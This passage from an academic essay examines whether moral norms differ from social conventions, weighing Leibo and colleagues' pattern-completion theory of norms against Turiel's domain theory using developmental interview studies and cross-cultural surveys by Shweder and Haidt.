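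The conjecture about stability also needs to be qualified, since Centola's result implies that a determined minority can overturn an established convention. The formal definitions don't specify how large that minority must be. They require only that new precedents make a new response more likely, so a norm could give way to a few dissenters or last until nearly everyone has abandoned it.

### Doing without rewards

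None of these definitions includes a payoff. In game theory, a driver keeps left when everyone else does because keeping right would risk a crash. For Leibo and colleagues, the driver keeps left simply because keeping right is a very improbable continuation of everything the driver has seen others do.

Leibo and colleagues broke with equilibrium theories gradually. The 2024 paper already does without rewards as the basic explanation of behaviour. But its discussion of arbitrariness still explains why norms persist by appealing to incentives that restore a self-enforcing equilibrium after someone deviates. In a talk in March 2025, Leibo introduced the theory with payoff tables and described social progress as a series of moves to better equilibria, although he added that he wasn't the biggest fan of game theory. By 2026, the group was presenting equilibrium theories as the main rivals to its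 own.

Its main objection to such theories is that they take people's tastes as given. In the pattern-completion model, tastes develop as people draw conclusions about themselves. Someone with many happy memories of sixteenth-century Mongolian folk music, and few of electronic dance music, infers that they are the kind of person who prefers the folk music, and chooses it next time. Leibo and colleagues quote the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who thought that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, more than the other way round.

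Leibo and colleagues think that reward-based theories and their own can both fit the facts, but that theirs is simpler. They argue first that pattern completion can imitate the pursuit of a reward. If the workspace contains the sentence "The goal is to maximize quarterly profits", a capable network will continue with actions that raise profits. They then argue that both kinds of theory need a network with extensive knowledge of the world, but only the reward-based kind also needs someone to specify a reward, which researchers often get wrong. They compare reward functions to the epicycles that Ptolemy added to make his astronomy fit the planets.

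The second step is reasonable against a rival that contains a large trained network. It doesn't work against Lewis's telephone problem or Boyd and Richerson's model of punishment, which need only a few payoffs and no knowledge of the world. A language model has a huge number of parameters fitted to an enormous body of text, in much of which people are following norms, stating them or arguing about them. Pattern completion may be a single mechanism, but a theory that relies on such a network has assumed much of what we might want a theory of norms to explain.

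Leibo and colleagues (2024) also assume that the network's choices reflect "reasonably sensible and stable preferences". The researcher no longer writes these preferences by hand, but they still come from outside the simulation, through the training text, and are harder to inspect than a payoff table. Developers also fine-tune many language models with rewards, which Leibo and colleagues list among the ways to give a model implicit norms. A researcher who simulated people with one of these models would still be relying on rewards.

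The first step also has a drawback, because a network that can imitate any reward-seeker is compatible with almost any behaviour. The theory therefore excludes little, and its simplicity counts for less. When a simulated person fails to maximise profits, for example, the researcher can attribute this to a weak network or a faulty chain of reasoning.

A better argument for the approach is practical. A network trained on a society's writing can supply thousands of details about tips, titles and funerals that nobody could write into a payoff table. This makes it a good tool for simulating adults who already share a culture. The game-theoretic models are simpler for explaining how a norm could arise among people who have none.

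### Explicit norms, implicit norms and consolidation

Leibo and colleagues divide norms according to whether people can state them precisely in words that the whole community shares. Explicit norms include laws and proverbs, such as "do unto others as you would have them do unto you". Implicit norms are ones that people apply fairly consistently but can't state precisely. Most people notice when someone stands too close to them, but they would give different answers if asked for the correct distance. Similarly, in many countries leaving no tip is plainly wrong, but no exact rule covers every restaurant.

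In the model, explicit norms are stored in memory and affect behaviour when they come to mind. Implicit norms are part of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so they affect behaviour without coming to mind. A norm can move from memory into the weights through repetition, a process that Leibo and colleagues call consolidation. For example, someone playing a card game for the first time has to keep recalling the rules. After enough games, they no longer need to, and deleting their memory of learning the rules would not change how they play.

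Leibo and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories, holds recently learned explicit norms, and that the neocortex gradually absorbs them, partly during sleep. They also cite patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, who made sexual remarks to research staff or lifted them off their feet to kiss them. Leibo and colleagues think that these patients had lost implicit norms, because the patients could still behave themselves with effort.

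When an explicit and an implicit norm conflict, Leibo and colleagues expect the implicit one to prevail, at least in private. They use this to explain what the psychologist Jonathan Haidt calls moral dumbfounding. Haidt and colleagues asked people about harmless but offensive acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog or cleaning the toilet with the national flag in private. Some people kept condemning the acts after they ran out of reasons. According to the theory, these people also accept the explicit norm that harmless and fair acts are permissible, but it can't override their implicit norm against the acts. Explicit norms are easier to argue away. For example, a person who feels obliged to give money to the distant poor may stop feeling obliged after reflecting that richer people don't give.

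In public, likely sanctions also matter. On a road where the limit is 65 miles per hour but everyone drives 75, a driver may obey the sign one day and follow the traffic the next.

Consolidation is a problem for the memory-editing test, which changes a person's memories but not the network's weights. If "hello" has consolidated, the person might go on saying it after the edit, and the most deeply ingrained convention would then not look like a convention. The natural fix is to retrain the network on the edited past. But the test then depends on what the person would be like after a different upbringing, which is much harder to establish than the effect of changing some memories.

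### Norms that feel unconditional

People feel bound by some norms whatever others do or expect. Bicchieri treats these as moral rules and distinguishes them from social norms. Leibo and colleagues explain the same feeling without positing a separate kind of rule. In their theory, the most consolidated implicit moral norms take precedence over others, so people come to see them as unconditional and the rest as depending on what others expect.

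A habit can be thoroughly consolidated without feeling at all unconditional. An experienced British driver keeps left so automatically that she may drift to the wrong side of the road when she first drives in France. Yet she doesn't think French drivers are doing anything wrong, and if Parliament changed the rule, she would expect to switch, as Swedish drivers did in 1967.

Conversational distance, one of Leibo and colleagues' standard examples of an implicit norm, raises the same problem. They cite a study in which Japanese people sat farther apart while talking than Americans, who sat farther apart than Venezuelans. A Japanese visitor to Caracas might feel crowded without concluding that Venezuelans behave badly towards each other. Most people do regard the ban on murder as unconditional, yet it is very easy to put into words.

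The best reply relies on the word "moral" in the explanation. Perhaps consolidation makes a norm feel unconditional only if people have also moralised it, by talking about it as something that overrides other norms and applies everywhere. Leibo and colleagues regard such talk as a kind of sanction. The British driver has heard all her life that other countries drive on the right, and this knowledge has consolidated along with her habit of driving on the left. But she has never heard that hitting people is acceptable in other countries. When asked whether driving on the right or hitting people would be acceptable where the local rules allowed it, she therefore continues a different pattern in each case.

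This reply is plausible, but it changes the explanation. The difference now comes from what people say about each norm, and depth of consolidation explains little of it. The reply also leaves open why communities describe hitting as wrong everywhere but driving rules as local. A conventionalist might answer that groups that talked this way about violence lasted longer, while a domain theorist would say that people talk this way because hitting hurts in every country.

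A new kind of cruelty poses a different problem. Suppose a man discovers that he can make strangers' hearing implants emit a painful noise, and does so because he enjoys watching them clutch their heads. Most people would condemn this at once, even though nobody has done it before and so there is no history of disapproval.

The theory has a better answer here, because a network can respond to cases it hasn't encountered. It has learned from many examples of people condemning those who torment others for fun, and it can extend the pattern to a new act of the same type, just as a language model can continue a sentence that nobody has written before.

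However, the network also has to identify the type. Outwardly, the man with the implants has little in common with a playground bully. He strikes nobody, leaves no mark and never goes near his victims. But both make someone suffer for their own amusement. A network that extends the pattern correctly must have learned to treat suffering as important and to ignore details such as whether anyone threw a punch. That is close to the moral category that domain theorists describe, except that the network acquired it from other people's talk and reactions. The answer preserves claim 1, but it makes claim 3, that the mind doesn't treat moral norms as a special kind, harder to maintain.

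### The reservation about harm

In the 2024 paper's section on moralisation, Leibo and colleagues write that most norms have largely arbitrary content but that some may be "deeply non-arbitrary". They suggest that there may be universal moral truths that every culture must recognise to function and survive competition with other groups. Following Turiel, they give minimising harm and maximising equality among a group's members as possible examples. They find it plausible that such norms make a society more stable and that a society without them would be hard to maintain.

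They then write that they "need not take a stance" on whether these norms are as timeless as they feel, or whether an outside observer would find some norms more effective than others. The theory requires only that norms have a large arbitrary part, such as the current usage of particular words.

In 2026, Leibo and colleagues go slightly further, writing that some norms, such as those critical for cooperation, are "likely non-arbitrary". But they add that the mechanisms by which norms emerge and persist do little to constrain their content. The two statements are compatible because competition between groups can eliminate rules that precedent and sanctions could have sustained.

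### Which of the four claims they make

Leibo and colleagues clearly assert claim 1. Sanctioning is part of their definition of a norm, and they think people get most of their behaviour from others rather than from individual trial and error.

Leibo and colleagues assert claim 2 for a large share of norms but leave room for exceptions involving harm, equality and cooperation. Claim 2 is about every norm, so they assert it in full only on the weak reading, that the opposite norm is at least imaginable.

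Claim 3 is harder to attribute to Leibo and colleagues. In 2024, they followed the political theorist Michael Walzer in holding that people feel breaches of their culture's more contingent rules just as strongly as breaches of rules that all cultures may share. This view and their assumption that people have trouble picking out silly rules both point towards claim 3. But a person can feel equally strongly about two rules and still think that only one would hold if everyone agreed to drop both.

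The use of a single network doesn't establish claim 3 either. The same network leads Alice to avoid eating both a forbidden apple and a plate, but nobody would conclude that she regards the plate as taboo. One network can learn many categories, and whether it learns a moral one depends on what it is exposed to.

The brain studies that Leibo and colleagues cite are similarly inconclusive. In one, harmful and merely conventional offences activated some of the same regions, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is involved in valuing things. In another, psychopaths' activity in that area did not differ between moral and non-moral stories, which the researchers treated as an impairment. This suggests that the activity does differ in most people, although a non-moral story need not be about a convention.

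Leibo and colleagues come close to claim 4. They hold that one statement justifies another only by the standards of argument that a particular group accepts, and that those standards are themselves norms. They also deny that there is a neutral viewpoint from which "appropriate" corresponds neatly to "morally good", and point out that people once considered slavery appropriate. However, they allow that there may be moral truths every culture has to recognise, so they leave open whether the norm against cruelty has a basis beyond any one community's approval.

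## Interviews with children about moral and conventional rules

Turiel's question, whether an act would still be wrong without a rule against it, tests claim 3, that the mind does not treat moral norms as a special kind. The youngest children's answers are the most informative, because a three-year-old who treats hitting and bad manners differently hasn't learned to do so from years of schooling. The child has, however, had plenty of time to learn it from other people's reactions.

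### The moral–conventional task

The interviewer first describes a child breaking a rule, often using a picture and a familiar setting, and asks whether the act is OK. Each of the next few questions changes one circumstance. The table below adapts its wording for hitting from *Reciprocal Associations Between Young Children's Developing Moral Judgments and Theory of Mind* (Smetana, Jambon and colleagues, 2012), where it was used with children aged about two and a half to four. The table also includes a question about time, from Turiel's version of the task, and parallel questions about calling a teacher by her first name.

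| What changes | Hitting | Calling the teacher "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Is it OK for Tom to hit another child? | Is it OK for Tom to call his teacher "Mary"? |
| The rule | What if nobody had ever told Tom that hitting was wrong? | What if the school had no rule about teachers' names? |
| The authority | What if all the teachers agreed that children could hit? | What if the teacher said that children could call her "Mary"? |
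| The place | What if Tom did it at home, or at another school? | What if Tom went to a school where everyone used first names? |
| The time | What if it happened a long time ago? | What if it happened a long time ago? |

Researchers call the answers to the questions about changed circumstances criterion judgments. If a child says that the act is wrong and would still be wrong with permission, in other places and at other times, the researcher classifies the judgment as moral. If the child says that the act is wrong but would be fine with permission or in another place, the researcher classifies the judgment as conventional.

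Finally, the interviewer asks why the act is wrong. Domain theorists expect children to justify moral judgments by citing harm, unfairness or rights, and conventional ones by citing rules, customs, the need for order or the risk of punishment. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* gives typical answers. Children condemn hitting "because it hurts", but they accept calling a teacher by their first name if the teacher agrees, and think school leaders can decide whether to allow it.

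The scheme has no category for mixed answers. A child might say that nobody has the power to permit an act but that it is all right for people elsewhere to do it. Under the scheme, this judgment is neither moral nor conventional.

The classification does not depend on how bad an act is. Killen and Smetana (2015), in *Origins and Development of Morality*, point out that people also speak of good and bad ways to brush one's teeth or do algebra. A child can therefore think a breach of convention is very serious and still think a teacher could have allowed it.

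Studies also use the label "authority independence" for different questions. Smetana and colleagues asked whether the act would be OK if the teacher didn't see it. A child who says no understands that an act can be wrong even if it goes unpunished. But plenty of people think breaking a dress code is wrong even when nobody sees it, so asking whether the act would be OK if the teacher allowed it is a harder test.

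Turiel took his criteria from philosophers who were trying to define morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that those philosophers never agreed on a definition, and that Turiel gave no further argument for the criteria he chose. A critic can therefore accept that children's answers fall into two patterns and still doubt that answers in the first pattern express moral judgments.

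### What preschool children say

On MoralEdK12, Nucci quotes from an interview with a four-year-old girl about two things she had just seen at preschool. A boy had hit another child too hard, and she said this would be wrong even without a rule because the other child could get hurt and start to cry. Some children had been noisy, which she thought would be all right if there were no rule against it.

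Nucci and Turiel interviewed three- to five-year-olds in this way at ten preschools around Santa Cruz, California. One researcher recorded a description of each offence while another interviewed a child who had seen it. A judge who didn't know the hypothesis then sorted the descriptions. Injuries, losses and broken promises counted as moral offences, while making a mess, bad manners and skipping rope indoors counted as conventional ones. If a child said an offence was wrong whether or not there was a rule, the researchers took the child to see it as moral.

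The children agreed with the judge in 43 of 46 cases (93 per cent) in the preliminary results presented in *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children* (Nucci and Turiel 1976). The published study, *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children* (Nucci and Turiel 1978), reported 83 per cent agreement. Children who answered at random would have agreed about half the time. The result is impressive because the children were judging real events that nobody had selected for clarity, but it rests only on the question about rules.

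Judith Smetana, another leading domain theorist, studied children of a similar age in 1981. According to the online article *Studies of the Moral–Conventional Distinction* (2011), her work and Nucci and Turiel's showed that four-year-olds distinguish fairly firmly between familiar moral and conventional offences at home and at preschool. The article also describes Smetana and Braeges's 1990 study of toddlers. At about two and a half, the children were more likely to say that unprovoked hitting was wrong both at home and at another day-care centre than to say the same of not putting toys away, but they made no distinction on the other criteria. By about three and a half, children also considered the moral offences more serious and less dependent on rules.

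The toddlers' answers may simply reflect their experience. A two-year-old has probably heard adults forbid hitting everywhere she has been, but may have to put toys away at day care and not at home. She could then correctly answer whether a rule applies in other places by remembering where she has met it. She would find it harder to answer from memory whether hitting would be wrong if no rule forbade it, since few children have been anywhere that allows hitting.

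More recent work also suggests that the distinction develops gradually. *The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances*, a study from Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, followed children from age two and a half to three and a half. Over that year, the children increasingly differentiated the two kinds of norm, and their moral judgments became more stable.

Some results fit domain theory less well. In *No Fair!*, Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026) interviewed 62 four-year-olds, who rated moral offences as more serious than conventional ones. But when asked whether an act would be OK if the teacher allowed it, the children answered "not okay" 70 per cent of the time for moral offences and 64 per cent of the time for conventional ones. This difference was small enough to be due to chance, and an earlier study of four-year-olds had found much the same.

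These children gave the expected answer about moral offences, but they treated conventions as though a teacher had no power to change them. *Preschoolers but not adults treat instrumental norms as imperatives* reports that young children similarly treat instructions for practical tasks as binding, regardless of what the person is trying to achieve. So children may begin by treating most rules as fixed and only later learn which ones people can change. That would be closer than Turiel's account to the single starting point that Piaget and Kohlberg described, except that these children were not simply deferring to adults.

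Seriousness may explain part of the classic result. Hitting is worse than chewing gum in class, and children may be less willing to excuse a bad offence than a trivial one, whatever its kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2002 conference paper by Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker that compared moral and conventional offences children considered equally serious. The children did not distinguish the two kinds when judging whether an offence depended on a rule, or in the reasons they gave. If this finding holds up, it is a real problem for domain theory, but a single conference paper can't outweigh the more than 100 studies that *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* counts on the other side.

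Young children also treat the two kinds of rule differently when nobody is interviewing them. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* summarises experiments in which three-year-olds protested when a puppet tried to opt out of a moral rule, but not when it tried to opt out of a conventional one. They also enforced moral rules on everyone, but conventional rules only on members of their own group. This makes it unlikely that the distinction is just a product of the interviewers' questions.

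### When the authority is God

A teacher is a fairly weak authority, and a child may suspect that a teacher who permits hitting has made a mistake. Nucci and Turiel therefore asked religious children about God, an authority they could not easily dismiss.

For *God's Word, Religious Rules* (1993), Nucci and Turiel interviewed 64 Amish-Mennonite children aged 10 to 16 about four moral rules and seven nonmoral rules of their religion. They asked another 64 children, from a Dutch Reform Calvinist background, whether a command from God could make a harmful act right. A second study, with 64 Conservative and 32 Orthodox Jewish children, repeated the basic design.

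Kunzman (2003), in *Religion, Ethics and the Implications for Moral Education*, illustrates the four main questions with stealing. Could religious authorities remove the rule against stealing? Would stealing be wrong for people whose religion had no rule against it? Would it be wrong if God had said nothing about it? Would it be right if God had commanded it?

More than 90 per cent of the children said moral offences were wrong even for people whose religion had no rule against them. They generally thought the nonmoral rules didn't apply to outsiders and depended on God's word. A 1997 dissertation, *The Role of Religion in the Domain Theory of Moral Development*, found that most of the 51 Orthodox Jewish adolescents in its sample also thought clear moral rules applied to outsiders and didn't depend on God's word.

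However, the children also thought that religious authorities could not change some of the nonmoral rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Orthodox Jewish children saw several religious rules as independent of authority but binding only on Jews. These rules are neither moral nor conventional by Turiel's criteria, which suggests that authority independence and generalizability are separate features. Playground rules usually have both or neither, but other rules can have just one.

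About 75 per cent of the Jewish children's justifications for moral rules mentioned harm or injustice, compared with only 40 per cent of the Mennonite children's. Kunzman adds that, in the published transcripts, children who gave such reasons often also referred to God's law. Sam, an 11-year-old Mennonite, kept saying that stealing was wrong because God had forbidden it to everybody, but he also thought it would still be wrong if God had never mentioned it.

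The question about a command to steal or kill produced the least clear answers. Cathy, aged 10, said stealing was wrong because it hurt people but would be acceptable if God said so. Faith, aged 17, was uncomfortable with the idea of a God who commanded murder. When the interviewer asked whether killing would be all right if God were different, she replied, "That changes the whole thing", and said she didn't know.

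Nucci concluded that even deeply religious children base morality on criteria independent of God's word. Kunzman objects that these children believe God is perfectly good by definition, so to answer the question they have to imagine that their God doesn't exist. If so, their answers reveal little about how they would respond to a command from the God they believe in. He thinks the interviews show only that God's word is not the children's sole source of moral knowledge.

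Kunzman is right about the fourth question, but claim 3 depends more on the second and third. The children treated stealing differently from most of the practices specific to their religion, although they had learned about both from the same parents and scriptures. This is evidence against claim 3 but not against claim 1, since a religious community may well teach its children that some commandments apply to everyone and others only to believers.

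In *Children deny that God could change morality*, Reinecke and Solomon recently asked 129 American children whether God could change widely shared moral rules (such as the rule against calling people mean names), controversial moral claims, and physical facts (such as that fire is hotter than snow). Older children were more likely to say that there were limits on God's power to change morality. But the four- to six-year-olds did not yet treat the widely shared moral rules differently, which again suggests that parts of the distinction appear later than the classic studies imply.

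### Older children and harder cases

Domain theorists think moral development continues after children can distinguish moral violations such as hitting from bad manners. Dahl and Srinivasan describe three ways this happens. Children acquire new concerns, such as political rights, get better at weighing concerns against one another, and learn facts that change how their existing concerns apply. For example, teenagers who learn how social institutions produce inequality may become more willing to support redistribution.

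In *Capturing the Complexity of Moral Development and Education* (2009), Nucci and Turiel report interviews with children and adolescents between 7 and 17. Almost all said unprovoked hitting was wrong. They disagreed much more about a story in which a boy or girl who is short of money for an outing sees another bus passenger drop a ten-dollar bill without noticing.

Eight-year-olds generally thought keeping the money was stealing. More than half of the 14-year-olds thought the finder had a right to keep it, and one explained that the money was "in nowhere land". By 16 or 17, most participants again said the finder had no right to keep it, reasoning that the finder knows whose money it is. When the passenger was disabled, nearly everyone at every age said the finder should return it.

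This U-shaped pattern doesn't fit well with a simple picture in which children gradually absorb adults' views, since the eight-year-olds were closer to the 17-year-olds than the 14-year-olds were. Nucci and Turiel think the younger teenagers had noticed a real ambiguity and not yet resolved it. A conventionalist could reply that 14-year-olds learn a lot from each other, and that "finders keepers" may be a norm of that age group. The interviews don't rule this out, but the 14-year-olds focused on how the money came to be on the floor, and their explanations look more like reasoning about a difficult case than repeating a saying.

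### How a child could work out that hitting is wrong

Turiel explains how young children distinguish moral from conventional rules by starting with what they can observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his 1983 example, which is set in a nursery school. One child wants a swing that another is using, so he pushes the other child off and hits him. A child watching knows from experience that pain is unpleasant, and connects this with the victim's distress. She considers whether the attacker had a good reason. Then she imagines the same scene without the attack, judges that it would be better if the victim were unharmed, and concludes that people ought not to hit each other.

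Turiel thinks that a child who sees one person hit another can learn that hitting is wrong without being told so, copying anyone, or recognising that the attacker has broken a rule. The lesson is more vivid if she is the victim herself. Children can't learn conventions, such as forms of address, in this way.

Critics have often taken this account for a theory of innate moral knowledge. Nucci and Turiel reply that children have a great deal of social experience in their first few years, so a distinction that appears by age three or four need not be innate.

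However, the child's conclusion doesn't follow from what she has observed. Her reasoning is roughly this:

1. Hitting hurts the victim.
2. It would be better if the victim were unharmed.
3. Therefore, people ought not to hit each other.

Suppose she watches a running race instead, and the child who comes second bursts into tears. She may well think it would be better if he weren't upset, but she would be wrong to conclude that people ought not to win races. To reach the conclusion about hitting, she needs a further premise, such as that people ought not to hurt others without a good reason, and some idea of what counts as a good reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turiel's account doesn't explain where she gets these. If the inference isn't meant to be deductive, Turiel still has to explain what kind of inference it is and how a young child becomes able to make it.

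Other people may supply the premise. The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks that children learn rules against harm mainly from those around them, just as they learn rules about clothes. He thinks harm rules differ because thinking about suffering arouses strong emotion. On this view, claim 1 is true of the rule against hitting and claim 3 is false, since children learn the rule socially but then process it differently from a dress code.

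Alternatively, something like the premise may be innate. Edward Royzman and his colleagues suggest that humans may have evolved a basic prohibition on harming people, which gives some of the rules they learn a special status. If so, Claim 1 is at best incomplete.

A domain theorist might instead say that the child generalises from her own case. She objects when others hit her, so she realises that others can object when she hits them. This reasoning is plausible for older children but less plausible for a three-year-old. Nucci and Turiel themselves write that young children's morality does not yet involve fairness as reciprocity, and that until about seven it mostly concerns avoiding direct harm.

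Turiel's account also requires young children to understand a lot about motives. Smetana and colleagues describe an experiment by Melanie Killen and others about a child who accidentally throws away someone else's treasured object. Children who did not yet understand that people can have false beliefs misread the intention and judged the accident more harshly. Perhaps the earliest moral judgments are simpler than the ones Turiel describes, and depend mostly on the harm rather than the reason for it.

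Smetana and colleagues suspected that moral judgment and theory of mind help each other to develop. They tested 70 children three times over a year. Those who were more inclined to say that hitting and teasing would still be wrong if the teacher didn't see had a better understanding of other minds six months later. But children who understood other minds better later judged that moral rules were more open to change and that offenders deserved less punishment. So children's answers don't simply become more "moral", by Turiel's criteria, as their understanding of other minds grows.

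Emotion seems to matter as well. In *Following My Head and My Heart* (2016), Ball, Smetana and Sturge-Apple studied 108 children aged about three and a half. The more empathic children judged moral offences to be more serious, but did not do the same for conventional offences. This is what we would expect on Nichols's view, but it is also compatible with Turiel's, because a more empathic child may be better at noticing that someone is hurt.

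### Who reacts to which offences

If children learn about morality from victims and about convention from adults, the two kinds of offence should provoke different reactions. Nucci and Turiel tested this in the same preschools where they interviewed children. Their preliminary results cover 48 moral and 50 conventional offences at four schools.

| | Moral offences | Conventional offences |
|---|---|---|
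| A child reacted | 82.5% | 8% |
| Only an adult reacted | 17.5% | 92% |
| Most common content of adults' reactions | The victim's injury or feelings (85%) | Commands or requests to behave properly (71%) |
| Average intensity of adults' reactions | 1.42 | 1.45 |

The children who reacted to moral offences were nearly always the victims. They reacted emotionally two thirds of the time, for example by crying or shouting, and physically a third of the time, for example by hitting back. Children reacted to only four conventional offences, and in three of these they were copying an adult.

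Adults reacted equally intensely to moral and conventional offences. One teacher told a boy who had drawn on something with a crayon that he would have to clean it up after school with scouring powder, and called his behaviour "ridiculous". Nucci and Turiel conclude that children can't be telling the two kinds of offence apart by how upset adults are. They think the offender learns what was wrong with the act directly from the victim's response, and that adults then mostly repeat this information.

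In the published study of all ten preschools, Nucci and Turiel found that children and adults responded to moral offences equally often, whereas in the preliminary results children had responded more than twice as often as adults. Adults still initiated almost all of the responses to conventional offences.

Larry Nucci and Maria Nucci observed older children at school and in playgrounds in 1982. By that age, children responded to each other's breaches of convention, often with ridicule or a reminder of the rule, but they responded to moral offences by pointing out the injury or unfairness. The responses to the two kinds of offence therefore differ in content even when children, rather than adults, are reacting.

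These observations support Turiel's account, but they also support a rival explanation. If people react differently to the two kinds of offence, a child could learn the distinction from their reactions. After a fight, she hears that hitting hurts and sees an adult encourage the victim to say how he feels, whereas after someone draws on the furniture, she hears that this is against the rules. When an interviewer later asks what would happen if there were no rule, she can recall what people usually say about each kind of act and answer that hitting would still hurt but drawing on the furniture would be all right.

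Leibo and colleagues could give the same explanation for why only some ingrained norms feel unconditional. This explanation is compatible with adults speaking equally forcefully about both kinds of rule, because the child would be learning from what they say. The interviews can therefore show that children treat some rules differently from an early age, but not why.

A domain theorist will answer that teachers talk about pain after a fight because someone is in pain. This is a good explanation of why teachers react this way, and a conventionalist needs an alternative to it. But it leaves open how each child learns the distinction. A community might have noticed that hitting hurts and then passed on a way of talking about it, so that later children didn't have to work it out for themselves.

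### Separating harm from what people say about it

Rottman and Young (2011) cite research suggesting that boisterous, outgoing children grasp certain moral concepts early, perhaps because they get into more fights and so see more of the consequences. Children who get into more fights also get more lectures about fighting, so this evidence fits both the view that children learn these concepts by seeing consequences and the view that they learn them from instruction.

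At the one Montessori school in the preschool study's preliminary sample, teachers did not respond to moral offences, though they often responded to conventional ones. If the children there distinguished the two kinds of offence as well as the other children did, they can't have relied on what those teachers said about hitting. But the 1976 paper gives only a combined figure for the children's interviews, and the children would in any case have heard about hitting at home.

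Studying younger children reduces the influence of other people's talk, but doesn't remove it. *18 month old humans discriminate moral* (Bownds, 2023) describes an experiment in which 18-month-olds watched an actor tear up a picture with a tool. An earlier conversation made this act harmful, harmless but done with the wrong tool, or no offence at all. The infants' pupils widened more and they showed more signs of concern when the act was harmful than when the tool was wrong. Since the action looked the same each time, they must have been responding to what it meant for someone.

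This is good evidence that sensitivity to harm comes before the ability to answer Turiel's questions. But an infant can feel concern for someone without judging that someone else has done wrong, and might be just as concerned if the picture had torn by accident. The infants also had time to learn from their families. Dahl and Srinivasan write that by their first birthday infants help and hit other people, and that family members respond with strong signals of encouragement and disapproval.

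Dahl and Srinivasan think children develop morally by actively making sense of such exchanges, so they can accept that adults' signals matter. Killen and Smetana likewise reject the idea that children absorb morality passively. They also suggest that adults' seemingly automatic moral responses may be habits that began as deliberation in childhood. This resembles consolidation in the theory of Leibo and colleagues, except that the child's own reasoning becomes automatic, as well as norms that others have stated.

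Both sides agree that children learn from other people and notice when someone is hurt, so a decisive test would have to set these two influences against each other. Adults would talk about a harmless act as though it hurt someone, and treat a mildly harmful one as merely against the rules. The children would then answer Turiel's questions. If their answers followed the harm they could see, that would favour Turiel, and if they followed the adults' talk, that would favour the conventionalist. Researchers could try this on a small scale with invented games, but they could hardly raise children this way. The nearest substitute is to compare societies that already disagree about which acts do harm.

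## Surveys that test the distinction among adults and across cultures

In the best-known comparison of this kind, published in 1987, the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues Mahapatra and Miller asked about the same acts in Bhubaneswar, a temple town in eastern India, and Hyde Park, a university neighbourhood in Chicago. Domain theory predicts that if people think an act is harmful, unjust or a violation of someone's rights, they will say it is wrong whatever the local rules are. If they think a forbidden act is none of these, they should say it would be fine under different rules.

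### The widow who eats fish

*Culture and moral development*, a later version of the study, describes the participants as adults and children aged 5 to 13. The Indians came from Brahman and "Untouchable" families, and the Americans from Jewish and Christian ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the practices they judged included sleeping arrangements, forms of address, wife-beating and funeral rites.

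The Americans and the Indians both condemned a man who kicked a sleeping dog, and both treated this as a moral offence. The Americans saw nothing wrong with an eldest son having a haircut and eating chicken the day after his father's death, or with a widow eating fish two or three times a week. The Indians thought both were serious offences and, by Shweder's criteria, moral ones. Shweder concluded that people in many non-Western societies regard very few rules as mere conventions.

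Turiel, Killen and Helwig replied in the same year that the two groups disagreed about facts. The Indians believed that a son who ate chicken so soon would prevent his father's soul from receiving salvation. They also believed fish is a "hot" food that might lead the widow to have sex, which would offend her husband's spirit and cause great suffering. On this reading, both communities accept that people should not make others suffer. An American who came to believe that a haircut could cost her father his salvation would probably put it off too.

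The reply shows that a researcher can't decide from the outside which acts are harmless. But it also raises a problem for Turiel's account of how children learn morality. A child can see a playmate cry, but because nobody can see a dead man's spirit suffer, someone has to tell her that fish excites widows and that this upsets their dead husbands. If beliefs like these turn a rule about food into a moral rule, children learn some moral rules by instruction, much as they learn conventions. The community may also have restricted widows first and explained the restriction afterwards, in which case the belief about harm wouldn't explain why people had the rule.

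Domain theorists also have cross-cultural evidence. Kelly and Stich list studies that found the usual pattern among Korean children, Chinese preschoolers, Ijo children in Nigeria and people of several ages in the Virgin Islands. However, these studies mostly compared acts that look obviously harmful to a Western observer with acts that look harmless, and the researchers didn't ask participants whether they agreed. Nisan (1987) found an exception in traditional Arab villages in Israel. Children there gave most of the moral pattern of answers for every offence he asked about, including mixed-sex bathing and calling a teacher by his first name, which is one of Turiel's standard examples of a convention.

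### Offensive acts that harm nobody

For his doctoral dissertation, Jonathan Haidt looked for acts that people would condemn despite seeing no harm in them. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) published the results as *Affect, Culture, and Morality, Or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*. They interviewed 360 adults and children of high and low social class in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre and the poorer, less westernised Recife. Besides the family that eats its dead dog and the person who cleans the toilet with the national flag, their stories included a brother and sister who kiss passionately in secret and a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking it. After each story, the interviewer asked who, if anyone, was hurt and how.

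Students at elite universities mostly treated these acts as matters of convention or personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, treated them as moral violations. Among these participants, emotional reactions to an act predicted moral judgments better than beliefs about harm did.

People in Recife moralised more than people in Philadelphia, and Porto Alegre fell in between. In all three cities, people of lower social class moralised more than people of higher class. Haidt describes the class difference as much greater than the difference between Brazil and the United States. A psychologist who surveyed only American undergraduates would have missed the disagreement within Philadelphia.

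How far this counts against domain theory depends on which questions researchers use to identify a judgment as moral. *The Cognitive Science of Moral Judgment and the Tower of Babel Problem* (Stich, 2024) shows that the two sides used quite different questions.

| Question | Turiel | Shweder | Haidt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it be wrong if an authority allowed it? | Yes | No | No |
| Is it wrong in other places? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
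| Is it wrong at other times? | Yes | No | No |
| How serious is it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Should someone stop or punish the person? | No | Yes | Yes |

Domain theorists object most strongly to the question about punishment, because people also punish breaches of convention. Someone can want a driver fined for parking on the wrong side of the street without thinking that parking there would be wrong if the council allowed it. Ratings of seriousness don't reliably separate moral from conventional breaches either. Turiel and his colleagues reported studies in which participants thought wearing pajamas to school was worse than stealing a pencil.

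Haidt's question about other places is harder to dismiss, because it comes close to Turiel's test of generalizability. He asked whether the custom was bad in a country where people often did such things. In 2008, Kelly and Stich wrote that his participants' judgments didn't depend on any authority or explicit rule, but Haidt never asked about permission from an authority, as Stich was pointing out by 2024.

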